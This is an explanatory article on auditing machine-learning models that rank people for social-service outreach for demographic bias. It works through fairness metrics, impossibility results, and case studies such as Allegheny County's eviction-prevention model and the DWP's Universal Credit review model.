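# Auditing outreach-ranking models in social services for demographic bias

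## How outreach ranking works and what a bias audit examines

Outreach ranking is the use of a statistical model to decide whom a social service should contact first. Outreach means seeking people out instead of waiting for them to apply. For example, a team might walk the streets at night to find someone sleeping rough, or a housing officer might ring a tenant who has fallen behind with the rent. Some charities and public agencies now rank people with machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past records. A bias audit checks whether the ranking, together with everything staff do after it, leaves some groups, such as women, older people or an ethnic minority, with less help than others.

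Services rank people because they cannot reach everybody. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (Moon and Guha, 2024) reports that many North American cities have too few shelter places, and that a person at high risk may wait several years for permanent housing. Services there often used to work first come, first served. The US and Canada now require local "coordinated systems", which assess each person's needs on a standard scale and offer help in order of priority. Neither method is neutral, since a queue disadvantages people who arrive late or do not know where to go, and scoring disadvantages anyone who is ranked low.

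### From a case to a visit

A *case* is one person, household or report that the model scores. On the UK platform StreetLink, a case is an alert that someone sends about a person who seems to be sleeping rough. *A Recommendation and Risk Classification System for Connecting Rough Sleepers to Essential* (Wilde, Kimpel and colleagues, 2020) presents a ranking model built for the platform. Other agencies draw cases from their own files. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, uses a model called REACH VET to search health records for signs of suicide risk.

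The model gives each case a score, and a higher score means that a particular outcome is more likely, based on past records. The recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as "person found" or "used a shelter within 12 months", is called the *label*. Agencies seldom have a record of need itself, so they usually use a *proxy label* that stands in for it, and a model can predict this label very accurately and still rank the wrong people first. Shelter use, as a proxy for homelessness, misses anyone who sleeps in a car or on a friend's sofa. "Person found" is even further from need, since it depends on how well somebody described the location and on whether the person wants contact with outreach workers.

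The software then sorts the cases by score and puts forward the top *k*. This number, called *capacity*, is how many cases the outreach team can take on in a period, and it depends on budgets and staffing rather than need. If alerts double in January but the team stays the same size, a case needs a higher score to make the list, and a person who would have made it in June may miss it. With *k* fixed, any change that moves one group's cases onto the list pushes other cases off it.

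*Referral* is the decision to pass a case to an outreach team, which staff often make after looking at the list. An *override* is a staff decision that departs from the model's ranking. Overrides can correct the model's mistakes, as when a caseworker knows that the person moved into a hostel last week. They can also introduce bias that the ranking did not have.

The team then tries to contact the person. It may not find them, or they may turn the offer down. If they accept, suitable help has to be available. Moon and Guha give two examples of help that does not fit. Most shelters refuse pets, but an estimated 8 to 25% of homeless people in the US and Canada have one. And in one client database, one person's record represented a whole family, so caseworkers struggled to justify matching that family to a home with several bedrooms. The second problem affects parents but not single adults, and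 improving the ranking would not fix it.

Finally, somebody records what happened, but only for the cases someone chose to act on. These outcomes are called *selective labels*. If nobody followed up an alert, the agency doesn't know whether a team would have found the person. When the agency later retrains its model on these records, the model learns partly from the agency's earlier choices about whom to look for.

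### The terms for comparing groups

To compare groups, auditors work out a handful of rates for each one:

- The *base rate* is the share of a group's cases that are truly in need.
- The *selection rate* is the share of a group's cases that fall within the top *k*.
- *Recall*, also called the true positive rate, is the share of a group's people in need whom the model places in the top *k*.
- *Precision* is the share of a group's selected cases that are truly in need.
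- The *false omission rate* is the share of a group's unselected cases that are truly in need.
- A *disparity ratio* is one group's rate divided by the same rate for a reference group, so a ratio of 1 means that the two are equal.

These rates can support different conclusions about the same list. Suppose that 20% of the men's cases and 40% of the women's cases are in need, and that the model selects 20% of each group, so the selection rates are equal. Even if everyone selected is in need, the model reaches every man in need but only half of the women in need. Whether the list is fair depends on which rate matters, and that depends on how selection affects a person.

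### Systems that offer help and systems that look for wrongdoing

In an *assistive* system, people who are selected are offered something useful, so the main harm is failing to select someone who needed it. In a *punitive* system, such as one that picks benefit claims to check for fraud, people who are selected face suspicion and intrusion, so the main harm is selecting someone who has done nothing wrong.

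*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a system of the second type, a model that identifies claims for review. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for people of working age. The department says staff will make all the decisions, but researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants. The model works much like one used for outreach, picking cases from a large pool and passing them to staff.

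A gap in selection rates between groups has a different meaning in outreach than in fraud detection. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* describes an earlier automated system for detecting fraud in Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants. The legal charity gave evidence that this system discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. A high selection rate for older people is grounds for complaint in fraud detection, but in street outreach it would bring them more visits, and younger people might be the ones with a grievance. An auditor who applies a fraud-detection test to outreach without reversing it will flag the wrong group.

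Being picked for review can seriously harm a claimant. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) follows a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose claim the department began reviewing in August 2024, late 2025 and November 2026. She attempted suicide during the first review, and her doctor told the department that she was at risk. That review ended with a demand for nearly £2,000, so her selection was not clearly a mistake, although a complaints body found that the department had given her wrong advice about part of her claim. The department has apologised for the distress. The case is evidence of the harm repeated reviews can do, but it gives no evidence about the new model because Disability News Service does not report how the department chose her claim.

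Figures on who bears that burden are hard to get. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic (traits covered by British equality law, such as sex, age, race and disability). The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. That answer is compatible with the test reported four weeks later, because a model can select claims for review while people decide which of them to investigate. But it shows how much can be missed when figures cover only the human decision and not the selection before it.

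The department has published some analysis, and it committed to publishing work on bias in its automated systems after criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. A ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* refers to a fairness assessment of the Universal Credit advances model, covering April 2024 to March 2025. According to the same answer, the model is about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk advances. This figure measures accuracy and doesn't show whether the model's errors fall evenly across groups.

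The two types of system are less distinct than these examples suggest. Contact can be unwelcome even when the team means well. A person may sleep out of sight to avoid strangers, and a parent may fear that a visit about rent arrears will end in a child-protection file. Iowa Now's *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues* (2026) describes a framework for the use of AI in violence prevention by Aislinn Conrad, a social work researcher who used to investigate child abuse reports. While investigating, Conrad began to wonder whether poor children suffer more abuse or whether agencies just see more of them. She warns that a model may treat public assistance, unstable housing or earlier contact with social services as signs of risk, and so bring more scrutiny to families who are already struggling.

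Models for homelessness services use much the same information. Of the 58 algorithms that Moon and Guha examined, 25 took a person's history of using services as an input and 16 took involvement with the criminal justice system. So the same records, and conceivably the same score, could be used to decide whom a support worker visits or whom an investigator visits. Being selected for a check can also help a claimant. The DWP's "targeted case reviews" check whether a claimant receives the right amount, and as Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains, a claim at risk of error may be one that pays too little, so a review could bring some claimants more money. Auditors therefore need to establish what selection leads to in each programme before they decide which error to count, and in some programmes they will have to count both.

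### What auditors ask, and when

An audit of an outreach model follows the chain from its start, because a gap can open at any link.

- *Whom does the model score?* People without records, whom no passer-by reports, never become cases. The fairest possible ranking does nothing for them.
- *Whom does it select?* Here auditors compare the groups' places in the top *k*, using the rates above.
- *Whom do the teams serve?* Referrals, overrides, failed searches and refusals all come between a place on the list and any help.
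- *Who benefits?* Two groups can receive equal numbers of visits and still differ in how many people end up housed or safe. Conrad's own test of such technology, as Iowa Now reports it, is whether it improves families' access to services and their outcomes.
- *Compared with what?* The alternative might be a queue, the unaided judgement of staff, a simple rule or a lottery among eligible cases.

Agencies tend to skip the last question, how the model compares with the method it replaced, and the answer can reverse an audit's conclusion. A model that reaches 60% of the men in need and 50% of the women has a gap that needs explaining. If staff working without the model reached 50% of the men and 30% of the women, switching it off would leave both groups worse off and widen the gap. An agency that never measured its old method can't tell whether this would happen.

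Auditors can ask these questions at three stages. Before launch, they run the model on past records. This is inexpensive, puts nobody at risk, and can stop a bad model before it affects anyone. But the outcomes in those records reflect the old selection method, including its selective labels, and the test doesn't show how staff will respond to the new list.

*Shadow mode* means running the model on live data while staff still make decisions the old way. Auditors can then see how the model performs on current cases, including incomplete ones, and compare its top *k* with the cases staff chose. The disagreements are the most informative part, but the evidence for resolving them is limited. If the model ranks a woman near the top and staff do not refer her, no team goes out, and nobody learns whether the model was right.

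Auditors can observe the whole chain, from overrides to benefits, only when the model is in live use. By then, the model's rankings affect which outcomes the agency records, and any harm falls on real people. Results can also change as the caseload changes or as staff come to trust the list more or less. A clean result at launch therefore cannot be relied on indefinitely, so Conrad's framework calls for a fairness audit before deployment and regular reviews afterwards.

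### How rarely researchers check

Most published research on these models does not examine demographic bias. Moon and Guha collected 57 papers on homelessness algorithms published between 1998 and 2023 and found that nine, about 16%, examined fairness or bias. Yet 37 of the 58 algorithms in those papers used traits such as age, gender or education to make predictions, so many research teams evidently had at least some of the data they needed to compare groups but did not report a comparison.

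The count covers published work in English, and all but two of the papers come from the US or Canada. None comes from the UK, so the review leaves out the StreetLink model, whose developers set out to check it across demographic groups. It also cannot include proprietary systems that are closed to researchers, or audits that agencies carried out but did not publish. The count is good evidence of what researchers who design these algorithms have treated as part of their job, but much weaker evidence of how often agencies check the models they run.

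Many North American services have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to score how vulnerable homeless people are and to set priorities. Its creators have since begun to withdraw it, citing poor reliability, racial bias and doubts about whether it measures vulnerability at all. Eleven of the 58 algorithms used scores or answers from similar risk assessments as inputs. A model built on such a questionnaire can reproduce the questionnaire's bias in a new ranking even if race is not one of the model's variables.

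## Measuring unequal referral at the capacity limit

An invented charity has 10,000 cases and an outreach team that can take on 1,000 of them, so *k* = 1,000. Of the cases, 7,000 are men and 3,000 are women, and 20% of each group are in need, which makes 1,400 men and 600 women. The charity's model puts 800 men and 200 women in the top 1,000, of whom 480 men and 120 women are in need. A real charity would not know all of this, because much need goes unrecorded, but the full figures let us compare every measure on the same list.

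| Measure | Formula | Men | Women | Women ÷ men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | in need ÷ all cases | 1,400 ÷ 7,000 = 20% | 600 ÷ 3,000 = 20% | 1.00 |
| Selection rate at *k* | selected ÷ all cases | 800 ÷ 7,000 = 11.4% | 200 ÷ 3,000 = 6.7% | 0.58 |
| Recall at *k* | selected and in need ÷ in need | 480 ÷ 1,400 = 34.3% | 120 ÷ 600 = 20% | 0.58 |
| Precision at *k* | selected and in need ÷ selected | 480 ÷ 800 = 60% | 120 ÷ 200 = 60% | 1.00 |
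| False omission rate at *k* | unselected and in need ÷ unselected | 920 ÷ 6,200 = 14.8% | 480 ÷ 2,800 = 17.1% | 1.16 |

The last column is the disparity ratio, with men as the reference group.

A man's case is 1.7 times as likely as a woman's to get a place on the list. This difference in selection rates would not by itself establish bias if men were more often in need. Recall is the share of people in need who get a place, and it was 20% for women and 34.3% for men. At the men's rate, the list would have included about 206 women in need instead of 120.

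The false omission rate is the share of people left off the list who are in need, here 17.1% of the women and 14.8% of the men. Precision is the share of visits that go to someone in need. It can be used to check the complaint, which tends to come from managers or from other groups, that visits to one group are wasted. Here precision is 60% for both women and men.

This model would pass an audit that measured only precision, because the women on the list are as likely to be in need as the men. Precision is calculated only from the people on the list, so it does not reflect the 480 women in need who were left off.

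Auditors also need to decide how far from 1 a ratio may be. Many borrow the four-fifths rule from US employment law. Under that rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026). Aequitas, an open-source toolkit for bias audits, lets users apply the same tolerance to any rate, so that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 passes. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes the toolkit and several audits made with it.

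By that standard the charity fails on selection and recall, at 0.58, and passes on false omission, at 1.16. It would also pass on the *false negative rate*, the share of people in need whom the model misses, which is 1 minus recall. The model misses 65.7% of men in need and 80% of women in need, a ratio of 1.22. The result therefore depends on whether the auditor counts the people found or the people missed. This discrepancy grows as capacity shrinks. If a model finds 1% of the men in need and 0.5% of the women, the recall ratio is 0.5, but the ratio of the miss rates (99.5% to 99%) is almost 1. Auditors should therefore compare recall when places are scarce.

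### Why the measures conflict when base rates differ

The rates are tied together by arithmetic. Take the share of a group's cases that are both selected and in need. Multiplying the base rate by recall gives this share, and so does multiplying the selection rate by precision. The two products are therefore equal, and rearranging them gives

selection rate = recall × base rate ÷ precision.

For the charity's men this is 34.3% × 20% ÷ 60% = 11.4%, and for its women 20% × 20% ÷ 60% = 6.7%. The same identity holds for the ratios between groups. Since men and women have the same base rate and precision, the selection ratio equals the recall ratio, 0.58.

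The identity allows that number to equal 1. If the charity selected 700 men, 420 of them in need, and 300 women, 180 of them in need, both groups would have a selection rate of 10%, recall of 30%, precision of 60% and a false omission rate of 15.6%. A mathematical trade-off therefore does not explain the charity's gap, though the charity would need to test whether it could build a model that performs this well for women.

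Now suppose that 30% of the women are in need instead of 20%, for a total of 900. The women's base rate is then 1.5 times the men's, so the two groups cannot be equal on every measure. In each row below, the list still holds 1,000 people, 600 of them in need.

| Rates made equal | Selected (men, women) | Selection rate (men, women) | Recall (men, women) | Precision (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
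| Recall and precision | 609, 391 | 8.7%, 13.0% | 26.1%, 26.1% | 60%, 60% |
| Selection rate and precision | 700, 300 | 10%, 10% | 30%, 20% | 60%, 60% |
| Selection rate and recall | 700, 300 | 10%, 10% | 26.1%, 26.1% | 52.2%, 78.3% |

Any two of these rates can be equal for men and women, but never all three at once. In the top row, recall and precision match, but the false omission rate is 16.2% for men and 25.5% for women.

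The best-known dispute of this kind comes from criminal justice. The US news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend, it found that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that precision was equal for the two groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true of the same scores. She used an identity that brings in the *false positive rate*, the share of people without the outcome whom the model nonetheless selects:

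false positive rate = recall × (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision).

If two groups have equal precision but different base rates, their recall and false positive rates cannot both be equal. In Chouldechova's data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a recorded reoffence, so with equal precision, recall, the false positive rate or both had to differ. Her three options are to let recall, the false positive rate or precision differ. Lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to the white rate while keeping precision equal would have required the tool to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend. Chouldechova thinks letting precision differ may be preferable in at least some cases.

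Her analysis concerns penalties, where people are harmed by being flagged, whereas in outreach people in need are harmed by being missed. At equal precision, the group with the higher base rate will generally have the higher recall. That group is treated more harshly in sentencing but receives more visits in outreach, where people in need are more likely to be missed if they belong to the group where need is less common.

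Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a cut-off. They considered three conditions. The first is *calibration within groups*, which means that among the men with a score of 30%, 30% are truly in need, and likewise among the women. The second is that people in need have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people not in need do too. All three can hold only if both groups have the same base rate or the model predicts perfectly.

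The proof uses the fact that a group's calibrated scores add up to the number of its members in need. Suppose that in both groups the average score is *x* for people not in need and *y* for people in need. A group with a base rate of 20% must then satisfy 0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 0.2, and a group with a base rate of 30% must satisfy 0.7*x* + 0.3*y* = 0.3. The only values that fit both equations are *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which describe a perfect model. The theorem does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it would still apply if an agency went back to caseworkers' judgement.

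Requiring equal selection rates does not avoid the problem either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), reviewing earlier results, notes that any two of equal selection, equal error rates and calibration conflict. Similar conflicts arise when fairness is measured by how much each group gains instead of by errors. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) shows that two guarantees of equal effectiveness can be incompatible if they normalise the gains differently.

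These theorems do not determine which criterion to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one. The theorems also do not show that the unavoidable gap is large. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) found that many models come close to meeting several criteria at once if auditors tolerate small differences. This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that near-equality on all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, because that proof is restrictive only when the tolerance is very small, and the 0.8 to 1.25 range is wider than that. For example, if women's base rate is 1.5 times men's, a recall ratio of 0.9 and a precision ratio of 1.15 give a selection ratio of 1.17, so all three ratios fall within the range.

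*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) gives another way to reconcile equal error rates with equal precision when people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule. That assumption seems to fit compliance with a law better than sleeping rough.

### Calibration by group and overall accuracy

A single list ranks men and women against each other, so the same score should indicate the same likelihood of need for both. To check this, auditors group men's and women's cases into score bands and compare the share in need within each band. Suppose that among cases scored between 30% and 40%, half of the women but only 35% of the men turn out to be in need. The model is then underrating women, and some of them lose places to men who are less likely to need help. This error in the scores can't be justified as a trade-off.

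Passing the check is a much weaker result. A model with no useful information about women might give each of the charity's 3,000 women a score of 20%, their base rate. These scores would be perfectly calibrated for women, but if the cut-off for the top 1,000 were above 20%, no woman would get a place. A milder version of this could explain the charity's gap. If its records contain less detail about women, their scores will cluster near the average and few will reach the top. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) warns that such differences in information can lead to very unbalanced allocation when capacity is limited.

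Calibrated scores can also produce unequal precision, as Chouldechova points out, because precision depends on how the scores above the cut-off are distributed. Suppose everyone on a list has a score of either 80% or 50%, and each score means the same for men and women. If three quarters of the selected men have the higher score, the men's precision is 72.5%. If only a quarter of the selected women have it, the women's precision is 57.5%.

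Overall accuracy is even less informative about the list. The charity's model classifies 82.3% of men and 81.3% of women correctly, but most of these correct classifications are people who were not in need and whom the model did not select. A model that selected nobody would be 80% accurate for both groups.

Developers often report the AUC (area under the curve) instead, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen person in need above a randomly chosen person who is not in need. The AUC covers the whole ranking, so a developer can raise it by putting the 5,000th to 9,000th cases in a better order, even though none of those people will get a visit either way. Kumar, Sung and colleagues (2020) rejected the AUC for this reason in *A Machine Learning System for Retaining Patients in HIV Care*. They worked with a University of Chicago clinic and the city's health department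 to predict which patients would drop out of treatment. The clinic could offer extra support at about 10% of appointments, so they chose the clinic's model by its precision among the top 10% of scores.

### Choosing a measure for programmes that offer help

Saleiro and colleagues recommend comparing groups on the false negative rate (one minus recall) and the false omission rate, because the main harm in an assistive programme is missing someone who needed help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also suggests equal false negative rates for screening that triggers a second look. The moral argument for recall is that need creates the claim to help, so two people with the same need should have the same chance of a visit, whichever group they belong to.

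One audit in *Aequitas* covers an HIV clinic's retention model. Among the patients the model did not select, 8.9% of the men and 5.7% of the women later dropped out of care. These false omission rates were 10% and 6.4% under rules that imitated clinicians' judgement. By race, the model's rates were 8.6% for white patients and 7.2% for African American patients, against 10.7% and 7.7% under the rules. Saleiro and colleagues conclude that the model is less biased than the rules. The figures support this for race, since the ratio between the groups fell from 1.39 to 1.19. For sex, the model's greater accuracy lowered both rates and narrowed the gap from 3.6 to 3.2 percentage points, but the ratio stayed at 1.56. The audit also found a relatively high false negative rate among patients aged 18 to 25, a high-risk group in that city.

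Another audit by Saleiro and colleagues shows a weakness of the false omission rate. A large US city wanted to offer preventive help to the 150 people most likely to return to its criminal justice system, out of about 400,000. Because there were so few places, they judged false negative parity unsuitable and relied on false omission rates. These were 5.6% for African American people and 3.5% for white people, and they counted the ratio of 1.6 as a bias against African American people.

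That conclusion is doubtful. When a model selects very few people, a group's false omission rate is almost the same as its base rate, because nearly everyone in the group is unselected. The published figures imply that the pool held roughly 90,000 African American people. Even if all 150 places had gone to African American people who had the outcome, the group's false omission rate would have fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points. The ratio of 1.6 therefore mostly reflects their higher base rate, which no ranking could have changed.

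Recall still depends on who gets the places on the list. African American people were about twice as likely as white people to be listed. If precision was similar for the two groups, the identity gives a recall ratio of about 1.2 in favour of African American people, the opposite of what the audit reported. False omission rates are useful for evaluating a model when the outreach team reaches a tenth of its caseload, but they are of very little use when it reaches only a tiny fraction.

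Recall parity is also a problematic target because a service can achieve it by finding fewer men and no more women, an objection that philosophers call levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reviews this objection and also reports that when a decision-maker has to equalise precision or false omission rates, the best available rule sometimes selects the people with the lowest scores in one group. An outreach team following such a rule would pass over the people in that group it had most reason to visit. A gap in false omission rates is a good reason to investigate a model, but forcing it to close can make the list worse.

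#### Selection in proportion to population

Some services would rather give each group a share of places that matches its size. The main advantage of this approach is that it requires no outcome data. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted equal selection rates for this reason. A charity can compute selection rates on the day it draws up the list, whereas recall for a label such as "used a shelter within 12 months" takes a year to measure. Equal selection also gives some protection against a bad label. Unlike selection rates, recall will understate the gap between women and men if "person found" understates women's need because women hide better.

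It is difficult to decide whether places should be proportional to population, caseload or need. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, African American people make up 14% of the population. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) found that they were 55% of tenants facing eviction at the start of 2019, and 59% of those who became homeless within a year. Out of 100 places, they would get 14 by population, 55 by caseload and 59 by need. A rule based on population would exclude most of the people it was meant to protect. Caseload is close to need here only because the two groups have similar base rates of homelessness. *Unravelling* therefore recommends that auditors compare base rates before they rely on equal selection.

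#### Strict ranking by need

The alternative is to ignore groups and take the *k* people with the highest scores. If the scores are calibrated, this list contains more people in need than any other list the model could produce, because giving a place to someone further down would displace a person more likely to need it. This method also treats people with the same score the same way.

Two recent studies examine how much benefit can be lost by departing from strict ranking. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* compares several fairness rules with allocation purely by expected benefit and shows that, in the worst case, the loss can be unbounded. It also offers a version of recall parity with a bounded loss. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) tested fairness rules under hard capacity limits on three datasets. Capacity largely determined how many at-risk people any method found. But a method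 that imposed equal selection rates had a recall of only 0.6% on diabetes data, and one that imposed equal error rates did no better than random selection, at about 25%.

The diabetes result makes equal selection look worse than it is. A list chosen at random gives groups equal selection rates on average, and it would have found about 25% of the people at risk. A recall of 0.6% suggests that the method left most of its places empty or filled them very badly. Taking the highest-scoring 10% of men and the highest-scoring 10% of women would be a far better way to equalise selection, and any loss of recall would depend on how the people near the cut-off compare.

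The deeper objection to strict ranking is that the scores reflect a proxy label and the contents of the records rather than need itself. Someone with a long file can therefore outrank someone with the same need and no file. For an assistive programme, then, recall by group is the best main measure. Selection rates are useful alongside it as an early warning and a check on the label. Calibration and precision help explain a gap once auditors have found one.

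### The Allegheny County rental-assistance audit

Allegheny County pays rent arrears for some tenants who face eviction. Tenants had to call a helpline and join a waiting list, and many lost their homes before their turn came. Vajiac and colleagues built a model for the county's Department of Human Services that scores every tenant with a recent eviction filing, whether or not the tenant has asked for help. The model predicts whether a tenant will use homelessness services within the next 12 months, which about 2% do. It selects the 100 tenants with the highest scores, because the department can help 100 people a month. The county records shelter use for everyone, so the team could count the people the model missed.

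They trained more than 5,000 versions, each on data from before a given date, and tested them on outcomes in the following year. The two best were a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors. On average, both had a precision of 20% and a recall of 22% at the top 100. A simple rule that ranked tenants by how recently they had been homeless had a precision of 15% and a recall of 17%. The team also ranked tenants by time since a court order for eviction, longest first, as a stand-in for the waiting list. That ranking had a precision and recall of 3%.

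To assess fairness, the team compared recall for Black and white tenants. The average Black-to-white ratios for the two best models were 1.34 and 1.14. The team wanted a ratio above 1 because Black residents bear a disproportionate share of homelessness in the county. At 1.34, a white tenant who is about to become homeless is about three quarters as likely to get a place as a Black tenant in the same position. A symmetrical rule that accepts ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 would flag this as unfair to white tenants, while the team counted it as meeting its goal. Which view is right is not a mathematical question, so the agency has to state its aim before it sees the results. The choice of model also mattered, since two models with the same average accuracy produced quite different ratios.

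The female-to-male ratios were 0.90 and 0.87, which would both pass the four-fifths test. Vajiac and colleagues acknowledge that both models slightly under-serve women and say the issue needs further consideration, although their summary calls the system "fair and equitable across race and gender". In the group of tenants from January 2019, about 1.9% of the women and 1.5% of the men became homeless, so women had a somewhat lower chance of a place despite somewhat higher risk. Only 70 of these tenants became homeless, so the difference in risk could be chance, and an auditor would want confidence intervals around all of these ratios.

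The gap was far larger when the team divided tenants by whether they had been homeless before. Among tenants who became homeless, the random forest identified 55% of those who had been homeless before and 4% of those who had not. About half of those who become homeless are in the second group. The model relied heavily on past shelter stays and mental health crises, and someone whose problems have only just begun has no record of either. An audit restricted to race and sex would have missed this gap, which may also be related to the one between men and women. If women who become homeless are more likely than men to be doing so for the first time, the model's reliance on history could lower recall for women even if it treats men and women with the same history alike.

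The county has since started using the system. Baumann, one of its developers, says it produces weekly lists of about 30 people for outreach by the department and its partner organisations, and that a randomised trial began in early 2025. The outreach goes through people's existing contacts where possible, so a family with a child-welfare caseworker may hear about rental assistance from that caseworker. In Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention*, the department's director, Erin Dalton, says all its models undergo outside reviews of their methods and fairness. She also says that people at very high risk probably need more than money, while families with children can often avoid eviction with financial help alone. If so, the tenants at the top of the list are not always the ones rental assistance would help most.

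### Repeating the measures at other cut-offs and against the old process

A weekly list of 30 is a different list from a monthly top 100, and the published recall ratios apply only to the top 100. Ratios can change a great deal with the cut-off, even when the model stays the same. Suppose the invented charity also looks at what would happen with half or double its capacity:

| *k* | Men selected (in need) | Women selected (in need) | Recall, men | Recall, women | Recall ratio |
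|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 420 (294) | 80 (56) | 21.0% | 9.3% | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 800 (480) | 200 (120) | 34.3% | 20.0% | 0.58 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 (760) | 500 (240) | 54.3% | 40.0% | 0.74 |

In this example, women in need are concentrated just below the top of the ranking, so a larger team reaches many of them and a budget cut affects them most. Other data could show the opposite pattern. At *k* = 10,000 everyone gets a visit and the ratio is 1 for any model, so a developer who reports fairness at a high enough cut-off can make almost any ranking look even. Auditors should therefore report results at the agency's actual capacity first, and then at levels it might move to, such as its winter and summer staffing. A second agency that adopts the model should do the same for its own capacity. Kumar and colleagues suggest that other clinics could adjust the 10% threshold to suit their resources,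 and each of those clinics would need its own comparison between groups.

The other comparison is with the method the model replaces, using the same cases, the same *k* and the same label. Suppose the charity used to take cases in order of arrival, which was unrelated to need or sex. Of 1,000 places, 700 went to men and 300 to women, and 20% of each group were in need. Recall was 10% for both groups, a ratio of 1. The model's ratio is 0.58, but a woman in need is twice as likely to get a visit as she was under the queue. Auditors need to publish both the ratios and the underlying rates, because with ratios alone they would recommend going back to a system that was worse for women, and with recall alone they would miss that men gained far more than women did and that the charity should try to do better.

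Few real comparisons of this kind exist. Saleiro and colleagues audited both the existing methods and the models, and found that the existing methods were more biased in most cases. Vajiac and colleagues compared their models' accuracy with that of the old process, but published recall ratios by race and sex only for the models. Judging by their other figures, the two processes appear to reach different people. In one cohort, more than 80% of the tenants who received rental assistance through the helpline had never been homeless, a group in which the model finds only 4% of future cases. When the team ran the model in shadow mode from September 2022, only 12 of the 100 tenants it ranked highest received assistance through the usual route. Twenty-two of the 100 used homelessness services within a year, and 17 of those had neither applied for help nor received it.

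If the county had replaced the helpline with the model, it would probably have moved money away from people facing first-time homelessness. Instead it kept the helpline and added the outreach lists. An audit of this arrangement should count a tenant as reached if either the helpline or the lists found them, and compare this combined recall across groups.

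## Demographic data, small groups and sampling error

To compare recall across groups, auditors need to know which group each person belongs to and have enough people in each group for a meaningful comparison. Agencies often have neither. Their records can also omit a group entirely, and no rate calculated from those records will reveal the omission.

### Choosing groups and a comparison population

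Auditors should choose the groups before they see any results, because someone who chooses them afterwards can usually find a set that gives reassuring results or alarming ones. Auditors usually start with protected characteristics, and they should add other groups based on how the model works. In Allegheny County, for example, the widest gap was between tenants with and without a history of homelessness.

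The auditor also has to choose a comparison population: everyone who lives in the area, everyone in need, everyone who has been reported, or everyone the model scores. Suppose 2,000 men and 1,500 women in the invented charity's area are in need, but only 1,400 of the men and 600 of the women become cases. The model's list still includes 480 men and 120 women in need.

| Compared with | Men in need who get a place | Women in need who get a place | Women ÷ men |
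|---|---|---|---|
| People in need among the scored cases | 480 ÷ 1,400 = 34.3% | 120 ÷ 600 = 20% | 0.58 |
| Everyone in need in the area | 480 ÷ 2,000 = 24% | 120 ÷ 1,500 = 8% | 0.33 |

An audit of the model alone would give a ratio of 0.58. If nobody reported any women, the audit could not calculate a ratio, and the comparison might be missing from the results.

Resident population figures are easy to look up and show when a group is missing entirely, but they are a poor guide to need. In London, 25% of the women who answered a 2025 survey of women sleeping rough described themselves as Black, compared with 13.5% of the city's residents. The choice of comparison population also matters in law. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the example of firefighters in Brooklyn, whom a US court might compare with the population of Brooklyn or of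 all New York City. Some discrimination claims have failed because the comparison population was too broad.

An audit that compares against everyone in need requires a count that does not depend on the agency's own files. England's official count, the *Rough sleeping snapshot in England*, estimates how many people sleep rough on a single autumn night. Two charities, Solace Women's Aid and Single Homeless Project, lead a separate count of women. *Missing Women* (Wright, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) describes its two methods: a week-long survey, and meetings at which local services pool the names and birth dates of women they know to have slept rough in the past three months. In the 42 council areas that held these meetings, there were 290 women in the snapshot, 1,267 in the survey and 2,969 on the pooled lists. In six areas, the snapshot recorded no women and the lists had 162. Across all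 101 participating councils, the survey found 1,406 women, compared with 435 in the snapshot (Eichler, 2026, *Women sleeping rough missing from official homelessness figures*).

The tenfold difference overstates the undercount, because the snapshot covers one night and the lists cover three months. In 16 London boroughs, the lists held 1,149 women, 8.3 times the snapshot's 138. But CHAIN, the database that London's outreach teams use, had 626 women for a quarter of 2025, so the lists held 1.8 times as many. At least 523 women known to some local service were still missing from CHAIN. Definitions explain part of the remaining difference, since 65% of the women surveyed had stayed in places that the snapshot leaves out, such as buses.

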